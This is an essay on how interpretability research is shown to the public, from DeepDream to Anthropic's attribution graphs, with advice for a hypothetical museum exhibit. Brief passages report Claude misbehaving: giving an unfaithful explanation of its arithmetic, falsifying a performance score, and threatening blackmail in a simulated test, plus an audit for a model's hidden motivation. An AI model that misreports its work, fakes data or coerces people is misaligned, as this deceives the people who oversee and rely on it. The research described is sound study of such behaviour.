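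## What public demonstrations have shown

Few people outside AI companies read system cards. They are much more likely to have seen a public demonstration, such as a photograph full of strange animals or a chatbot that kept bringing up a bridge. Some demonstrations only give viewers a glimpse of a model and don't support any conclusion about it. Others teach how a type of network works. Makers who offer a demonstration as evidence for a claim about a particular model also need a test that the claim could have failed.

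### DeepDream

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, published pictures of clouds that had turned into creatures such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Dog-Fish". They had given a photograph to an image classifier, chosen one of its layers, and repeatedly adjusted the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer detected. If $h_k$ is the activity of neuron $k$ in the layer, the simplest version changes the picture $I$ in the direction

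$$\sum_k h_k \nabla_I h_k.$$

Each neuron shifts the picture toward the pattern it responds to, and the neurons that are already most active shift it most. A cloud that slightly resembles a bird therefore becomes more like a bird, which makes the same neurons more active at the next step. The network produced animals because its training images were mostly of animals. Lower layers produced only strokes and simple ornaments.

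Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that such techniques help people understand how networks classify images and check what the networks have learned. Their best example was a different kind of picture, a feature visualization for the class "dumbbell", which showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm, but they reported no test of this. A simple test would have been to show the network photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor.

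The creatures in DeepDream's cloud images are illustrations that give a rough idea of how abstract a layer's patterns are, but the researchers didn't alter the network or explain how they had chosen the photographs. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) later described DeepDream as showing only what is "interesting to the network", in contrast to newer work on individual neurons. By then, DeepDream had grown into a small art movement.

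### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar was a network that played the strategy game StarCraft II. In January 2019, the public could watch its matches against two professional players, TLO and MaNa, with two commentators. Blizzard's *Watch the DeepMind* provides a recording. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) accompanied the matches with an animation of the second game against MaNa, which showed the network's raw input, its internal activations, some of the actions it was considering, and its prediction of who would win.

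Viewers could follow the actions the model considered and compare its prediction with the result, but they could learn almost nothing from the activations because nothing connected them to a move or a plan. DeepMind released the animation for the entire game and replays of all 11 games, which avoided the common problem of showing only a few impressive moments.

DeepMind also theorized that AlphaStar won by making better strategic decisions, not just by clicking faster or seeing more of the map at once. To support this, DeepMind measured AlphaStar's speed and reaction time, then trained a second version that had to move a camera around the map as people do. The second version became almost as strong as the original on an internal leaderboard, although MaNa beat a prototype of it that had trained for only seven days. DeepMind did not use the animation as evidence. Retraining with the camera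 restriction could have refuted the theory, but no pattern of activations in the animation could have.

### The Activation Atlas

In March 2019, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues published *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which mapped what an image classifier called InceptionV1 had learned. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded a layer's activity at one random position in each. An algorithm then arranged the million records on a flat surface, with similar ones close together. The researchers divided the surface into a grid, averaged the records in each cell, and used feature visualization to turn each average into a small picture.

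In the resulting map, animal heads give way to fur, then legs, then bare ground, beaches and open water. The layout depends partly on the algorithm's settings, even though it looks like geography, and a badly chosen grid can average out an important feature. Carter and colleagues disclosed both problems. They also wrote that they had "cherry-picked" the close-ups in a comparison of fireboats and streetcars, and they let readers explore the other classes and layers.

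When the researchers used the atlas to compare the patterns that counted toward "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the shark patterns looked like a baseball. They suspected that the network was using the same detector for a ball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

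They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 photographs per class. The patches changed the network's label to the intended one in about two out of five cases, or about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise to check whether the original patches worked only by covering up the object. Some patches worked less well, such as the noodles meant to make the network label a frying pan as a wok.

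This is fairly good evidence that the atlas can suggest errors nobody was looking for. It is weaker evidence for the shared-detector explanation, because the researchers altered only the photographs. To test that explanation, they needed to suppress the detector inside the network and check whether the baseballs still caused the error. OpenAI, which helped create the atlas, told the public that understanding networks better "will let us identify weaknesses and investigate failures". Carter and colleagues were more cautious. They had tested only one network, and they expected other methods to be better at finding such patches systematically.

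### Golden Gate Claude

In the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, visitors wrote their own prompts to the modified model, so Anthropic could not select the best replies. When the programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked for pelican names, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

Visitors could not tell from the replies how Anthropic had produced them, since a hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have had much the same effect. Anthropic wrote that it had used neither an added instruction nor extra training, and called the alteration "precise, surgical". Visitors had to take this on trust or read the research paper. A slider for the feature's strength, or a choice of several features, would have let them test more themselves. "Surgical" describes the alteration better than its effects, since the bridge appeared in answers to most questions.

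The demonstration also didn't show how the unaltered model answers a question, so it did little to support Anthropic's larger claim that the company was beginning to understand how language models really work.

### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to the public. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave the technical account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Their main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between a prompt and the model's next word.

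One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers investigated in five steps:

1. **Build a more readable copy.** The layers of a language model contain attention, which moves information between words, and neurons, which process the information at each word. The researchers trained a substitute for the neurons. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time.
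2. **Correct the copy for this prompt.** The substitute doesn't reproduce the model's activity perfectly. The researchers add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model.
3. **Measure the connections.** With attention fixed, the input to a feature $t$ is, apart from a constant, a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, $\sum_s a_s w_{s\to t}$. Here $a_s$ is how active node $s$ is, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph.
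4. **Prune.** They remove nodes and arrows that have little effect on the answer.
5. **Group and label.** They read texts that activate each remaining feature, name it, and combine related features by hand into groups such as "Texas" or "say a capital".

Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 units from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 2 from error nodes. The graph would then explain 80% of its input, and the other 20% would come from activity that nobody can interpret. (These numbers are invented.)

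In the real graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "say a capital" to promote "Austin". Arrows also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

### How Anthropic tested the graphs

An attribution graph describes the readable copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers altered groups of features in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the results, which made it harder to change the explanation afterwards.

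Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

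The Sacramento result is the most informative of these because it separates the shortcut from the two-step path, whereas suppressing "Dallas" disrupts both. When "California" replaced "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento", even though the "Dallas" features were still there to promote "Austin" through the shortcut. This shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer. How much each path normally contributes remains unclear, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features. Some replacements that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

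The researchers held the altered activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guaranteed that direct effects before that layer would match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

In experiments on rhyme, researchers gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added "green", the line ended in "green". The interventions worked only at the line break, which fits the idea that the model selects the ending there.

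Anthropic expected to find that the model didn't plan its rhymes, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the evidence that it does. How often the model plans is less clear. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in that word 70% of the time. This shows that such features can set the ending, but not that the model normally uses them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The model may have improvised the others, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plan.

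### What the public version left out

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were not a random sample of what people ask Claude. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Anthropic's public post leaves out the estimate and simplifies several findings:

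| Subject | Technical paper | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas and Austin | Two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut | The model combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response" |
| Rhymes | Planned words found in about half the poems | "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead" |
| Success rate | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | No figure |
| Choice of examples | Successes, and "undoubtedly a biased sample" | "Some of the most striking" findings |
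| Coverage | A small fraction of the mechanisms | A fraction of the computation, even for short prompts |
| Use in safety audits | A "very significant likelihood" of missing something important | Could help to find hidden problems "with future refinement" |

The post's most serious simplification is in the Dallas example, because it changes the finding. The paper describes two processes working together, but readers of the post would conclude that the model reasons instead of relying on memory. Anthropic could have corrected this with one more sentence and disclosed the success rate with another.

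The post was still more careful than most demonstrations. Anthropic told readers that its tools could produce artifacts and that it took people a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. It also described the interventions, so readers could see why the findings rested on more than diagrams.

The post also gives a clear example of Claude answering correctly but giving an unfaithful explanation of its method. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the total while another works out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

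### Reading words from inside Claude

Anthropic's demonstrations in 2026 used words instead of diagrams. In May, its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the public to a tool for describing activations in English, again using the rhyme with "rabbit" as an example. The paper also included an incorrect description, which referred to a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text. In a test with a known answer, an auditor with the tool but without access to the training data found a model's hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

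People can try the tool on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a web page with prepared scenarios and a free chat. The page uses open models from the Llama and Gemma families. Visitors can learn how the tool behaves, including when it fails, but they can't check what Anthropic reported about Claude.

The evidence in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) is more varied. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to use that word later. Anthropic calls these patterns the J-space, after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes. The method turns the model's activity at a given moment into a list of words, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the reply.

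When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears on the list partway through. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. They also changed "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, and reported that Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This result makes the demonstration more convincing because it shows what the pattern does not affect.

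Other claims in the same post have less support. In one test, "manipulation" and "realistic" appeared on the list while Claude falsified a performance score. Anthropic wrote that "realistic" likely reflected an intent to make the fake data plausible. But the word could also reflect a judgment about the data without that intent, and Anthropic described no replacement test for this case. It did run one for a simulated blackmail scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail when researchers turned off patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", but never did with them left on. Readers therefore have to check whether an intervention supports each claim.

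Anthropic borrowed the term "global workspace" from a theory of consciousness but wrote that its findings don't show whether Claude is conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and also states that the work doesn't settle the question. Anthropic also published its code and invited comments from outside experts, so the method is easier for others to examine than Golden Gate Claude was.

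### Interactive teaching tools

Teaching tools have a more modest aim, for which a very small network is often enough. Hohman and colleagues describe Teachable Machines, a website where people train an image classifier with a webcam. A user shows it three objects, such as a pencil, a mug and a phone, and bars on the screen show which one the classifier detects. TensorFlow Playground lets people change a simple network and watch it learn, with no programming. ShapeShop trains a network on simple shapes and shows an image that strongly activates each class.

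Because users control the training data, they can also learn how errors arise. Someone could hold up the mug only in front of a window, train the classifier, and then point the camera at the window alone. If the bar for "mug" rises, the user has trained the classifier to use the window as a shortcut for recognizing the mug, and has discovered this without a heatmap.

Later tools cover more complicated networks. CNN Explainer lets users follow an image through a small convolutional network one operation at a time. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the browser and shows how its predictions for the next word change with the text. Both display the real calculations of the network they run, so that users can learn how its parts work. Neither is presented as a way to explain why a large commercial model gave a particular answer.

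Less evidence exists about how much people learn from these demonstrations. Hohman and colleagues call TensorFlow Playground a "go-to tool" for building intuition, which describes its popularity. CNN Explainer's developers reported from a qualitative user study that the tool helped people understand convolutional networks and that they enjoyed using it. Such a study can reveal confusing parts of a tool, but measuring learning would require testing people before and after they use it and comparing them with people who read an ordinary explanation. Hohman and colleagues call for better studies of how usable and useful such systems are.

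### How the press restated two demonstrations

Google trained its image classifiers the way everyone did, by showing them millions of images, and the new part was the pictures it made with them. Digital Trends' *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing* instead credits Google with "a fascinating leap forward in the realm of artificial intelligence" for the training. Mordvintsev and colleagues had described their methods as "simple techniques for peeking inside these networks".

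Coverage of the 2025 work made researchers' understanding of the models seem more complete than it was. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) begins with researchers who "say they have made a fundamental breakthrough" in understanding "exactly how" large language models operate. The headline presents this claim as fact. In its post, Anthropic wrote of "significant progress" and acknowledged that its method captured only part of what the model does, though the researchers may have used stronger words with the reporter. Anthropic also promised in the post's title to trace a model's thoughts, and it described the limits only after listing the discoveries.

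## Preparing a public demonstration

Suppose a museum wants to show visitors what happens inside an image classifier. Its exhibit will feature one unit, a single feature map in a middle layer, that seems to respond to spoked wheels. The museum and its figures are invented, but a company presenting a pattern inside a language model would face the same problems. The team should work in this order:

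1. State the claim.
2. Fix a rule for choosing examples before looking at any.
3. Show a random sample and some failures beside the best cases.
4. Test the claim by changing the model or the input.
5. Report how often the method works.
6. Check what a sample of viewers concluded.

The team has to write the claim and the rule before it looks for pictures, because once it has found a striking one, it will tend to make them fit that picture.

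### Stating the claim

The museum's first draft is "This unit detects wheels", which could mean several things that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The unit responds to wheels. | Photographs with wheels activate it more than similar ones without, in more than one collection. |
| The unit responds only to wheels. | A random sample of the photographs that activate it contains nothing else. |
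| The network uses the unit to recognize bicycles. | Switching the unit off makes the network miss bicycles, and switching off other units doesn't. |
| The team understands how the network recognizes bicycles. | The team can predict the network's answers to new photographs, including its mistakes. |

A common mistake is to show that a unit responds to wheels and then write that researchers understand how the network recognizes bicycles. Another is to test one network and present the result as a finding about AI in general.

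### Choosing examples by a fixed rule

If a label fits a unit by accident 5% of the time, a search through 100 units will almost certainly produce a false match. Assuming the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

If each feature has a 5% chance of matching a label by accident, a team that searches 100 features should expect about five accidental matches. If it finds 12 matches, nearly half could be accidents, and the match with the most striking picture could easily be one of them. A search through a million features would produce about 50,000 accidental matches. Trying many labels on one unit causes the same problem. With 20 labels, the chance that at least one fits by accident is 64%.

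The remedy is to test every match on photographs that played no part in the search. An accidental match then has only a 5% chance of passing again. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a more formal method that limits the expected share of false discoveries, for example to 10% of the 129 features it selected. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that many current findings about the insides of networks rest on a few examples or on informal judgment, which raises concerns about cherry-picking.

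The museum could use the following rule. The team draws 100 units at random from one layer. Two people separately label each unit from the ten photographs in one collection that activate it most, and the team keeps a label only if they agree. The team then takes the ten photographs in a second collection that activate the unit most, and confirms the label if it fits at least seven of them. The exhibit features the unit whose confirmed label fits the most of its ten photographs from the second collection. Suppose 34 units get an agreed label and the team confirms 19 of those labels.

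The team should publish the rule and disclose any later changes. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the analysis until the results make a good story, even if no one intends to mislead. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits (groups of connected units) doesn't hold up under reasonable changes in how researchers analyze it.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

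The second collection is necessary because a label that fits one dataset can fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora, the strongest examples for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were sentences that described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they were sentences about people taking out or handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

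Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained a neuron's strongest examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strongest examples for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest examples for a random mixture of neurons (33 sets) | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% |

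Random mixtures of neurons seemed as meaningful as single neurons, so a clear pattern is not evidence that a neuron is special. At least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets, so the museum needs two people to agree on a pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar topics lie close together, so sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers a different region, so the topics at the far end differ between datasets. Some meanings were consistent, however. The frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily along a neuron's direction in all four datasets more often than chance would explain.

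*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that each promote one particular next word, and so should behave more consistently, and because its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activity occurred in only one kind of text.

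### Showing ordinary examples and failures

The ten sentences that activate the unit most strongly, out of 164,246, are the top 0.006%. Even if the unit's label is accurate, these examples show viewers only how the unit behaves at its most extreme.

The museum should therefore add a random sample of the photographs that activate the unit to at least half its maximum. Suppose the team checks 20 and finds 13 spoked wheels, four umbrellas, two sliced oranges and one photograph that nobody can explain. The unit apparently responds to lines spreading from a center. If 35% of such photographs show something other than a wheel, a panel of eight chosen at random has a 97% chance of including at least one.

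The team also needs a rule for choosing which failures to show, or it may pick amusing ones that make the unit seem almost right. For a unit said to detect wheels, the team could show the photographs without wheels that activate the unit most and the photographs with wheels that activate it least.

### Optimized images

A feature visualization, an image optimized to activate a unit in a network, makes an attractive exhibit but is poor evidence of how the network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered a network so that its feature visualizations showed whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changed. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on such images if the developer might want to hide something.

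A museum is unlikely to tamper with the network it exhibits, so the test of an unaltered network is more relevant. If an optimized image for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the optimized image's activations resembled those of cat photographs about as little as the activations of photographs of other things did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

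Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, nobody can reliably use an optimized image to predict even whether a unit's response to a new photograph will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. The optimized image shows where the response is highest, which reveals very little about how the unit responds to other images.

They still consider the images useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a claim. They also recommend always showing real examples, although people can manipulate those too. Later methods try to make the images more informative: *VITAL* (2025) aligns them with the statistics of real photographs, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) aims to reveal what a feature responds to in a real photograph. These images may be easier to recognize, but recognizing a wheel in one doesn't establish that the network processes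 the image as it would a photograph of a wheel. The museum should run the similarity test on whichever method it uses.

### Changing the model or the input

Examples can show that a unit is active when a wheel is present. The team can test whether the wheel causes the activity by covering the wheel in each photograph, then covering an equal area elsewhere for comparison. They can test whether the network uses the unit by switching it off. Suppose the network recognizes 180 of 200 bicycles normally, 164 with this unit off, and 179 on average with some other unit off. The unit then contributes to recognizing bicycles, but the network still recognizes most of them without it.

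When a public demonstration goes wrong, it is usually because the team has nothing to compare its result with. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper reports that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and recommends testing each finding against specific alternatives.

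The museum can check whether its labels reflect learning by repeating the whole labeling procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If 15 of 100 units in the untrained copy also got confirmed labels, the 19 in the trained network would be very weak evidence of learning. If only one or two did, most of the 19 probably reflect something the network learned.

### Reporting how often the method works

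The museum confirmed a label for 19 of the 100 units it sampled from the layer. The true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%, so "about one in five" is accurate enough for a wall panel.

Teams often report a success rate with the wrong denominator, which should be every unit they examined. If two people examined 100 units, agreed on labels for 34, and the team confirmed 19 of those labels, the success rate is 19 of 100, not 19 of 34. Anthropic published an estimate of this kind for its attribution graphs, but only in the technical paper.

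### Checking what viewers concluded

Asking visitors whether they understood the exhibit measures how well they feel they understood it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more when they saw explanatory pictures with text from a language model than when they saw the pictures alone, but neither rating measures whether they understood it correctly.

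Viewers can agree on how a model reasoned and still be wrong. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a test in which 80 people read a model's written reasoning and tried to identify which steps depended on which. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

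The museum should therefore ask questions with known answers. It could show 100 visitors the draft exhibit and ask:

- Would this unit respond to an umbrella?
- For how many of the 100 units could the team find a reliable label?
- Could the team explain why the network got a particular photograph wrong?

The question about a particular photograph matters because people tend to overgeneralize. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews studies in which non-experts took an explanation of one result to apply to the whole model, or read more into a heatmap than it supported. If more than, say, 20 visitors think the team can label most units, the museum should rewrite the caption and test it on new people, because visitors who have already answered the questions will know what to look for.

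### What happens when lay people see limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports that admitting limitations slightly increased participants' trust, contrary to what exhibitors may fear. Each of the 418 UK participants saw 15 results from a skin cancer classifier, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. They rated each result from 0 to 100 but did not learn which ones were right.

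Before starting, one group saw no example results. Three others saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could change the result a lot. This group's average trust was about 73, compared with 67 in the group without examples. It did not differ significantly from the three groups that saw examples without the warning, so the warning may not have raised trust, but there was no sign that it lowered it.

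Ventura and colleagues also measured how far people's ratings were from the model's real performance, because higher trust isn't necessarily better. They found no evidence that the ratings got closer with practice. The set of 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in these distances, and the introduction explained only about 3% more. They conclude that the cases people see matter more than what people are told beforehand.

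That conclusion is weaker than the figures suggest. Most of the performance measures came from the same 15 cases, so the distances would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. In the trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. Both apparently matter, so a printed warning can't make up for showing only the best cases.

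### Brain images and weak explanations

*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) found that a picture of a brain made a news article only slightly more convincing. The paper reports ten attempts, with 1,971 people, to repeat a 2008 finding that articles about brain research seemed more credible with a brain image beside them. Participants read an article claiming that brain scans can detect lies, with or without a brain image, and rated their agreement from 1 to 4. When the new results were combined with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. A strong effect would have suggested that colorful pictures of a network's insides might also make weak claims convincing.

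Neuroscience wording had a clearer effect than pictures. Michael and colleagues also ran five replications of another 2008 study, in which irrelevant neuroscience wording made bad explanations more satisfying, and found a combined effect of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the picture studies measured agreement rather than satisfaction, and the article about lie detection already contained neuroscience without the picture.

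Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, tested the wording again online with 430 people and found that an irrelevant sentence about brain scans raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. In their classroom experiment, 887 students rated versions of one explanation from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the irrelevant sentence and 0.28 with it, so irrelevant technical detail can also lower the ratings of a good explanation.

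These results may not fully apply to pictures of what a network has learned. Michael and colleagues suggest that pictures have more influence when people can connect them to something they know, and visitors will recognize a wheel, while a brain scan means little to most readers. The museum should still check its wording first, because written reasons made wrong diagnoses more convincing to the public in the dermatology experiment.

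### Which simplifications are harmless

The museum needs to do the tests and publish them somewhere, but it can leave most of the random samples, controls and error rates out of the exhibit, as long as the caption is consistent with the results. Science communicators could fairly object that displaying all of this detail would overwhelm a good exhibit, and that visitors aren't looking for a technical paper.

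A simplification is harmless if someone who believes it still has the right expectations about what the network does and how much the researchers know.

| Finding | Harmless | Changes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The unit is one feature map in a middle layer of one network. | "A unit in an image-recognition network" | "How AI sees" |
| It responds to wheels, umbrellas and sliced oranges. | "Mostly wheels, and some other things with spokes" | "Wheels" |
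| With the unit off, the network recognizes 164 of 200 bicycles instead of 180. | "Without it, the network misses a few more bicycles" | "The network needs it to recognize bicycles" |
| The team confirmed labels for 19 of 100 units. | "About one in five" | No figure |

The accurate versions are a little longer and less exciting. If the museum has no room for them, it should make a smaller claim that is still interesting, such as "A picture that strongly activates one part of a network."

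### A caption for the wheel unit

A misleading caption for the exhibit might read:

> This picture shows what the AI's wheel detector responds to when the network identifies a bicycle. Examining the network's internal workings helps our researchers understand how AI recognizes objects.

The label "wheel detector" leaves out the umbrellas and oranges that also activate the unit. A computer made the picture to activate that one unit as strongly as possible, so it doesn't show how the network processes a photograph of a bicycle. The caption's last sentence presents one successful label as an understanding of AI in general, and visitors can't tell how many units the team tried.

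The team's results support this caption instead:

> This is one unit in an image-recognition network. It responds most strongly to spoked wheels, but also to umbrellas and sliced oranges. A computer made the colored picture to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and the photographs beside it are a random sample of those that activate the unit. When we switched the unit off, the network recognized 164 of 200 bicycles instead of 180. We examined 100 units and found reliable labels for only 19, of which this was the clearest.

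On a smaller panel, the museum could write:

> This unit responds most to spoked wheels, but also to umbrellas and sliced oranges. It was the clearest of the 100 units we examined, of which we could reliably label only 19.
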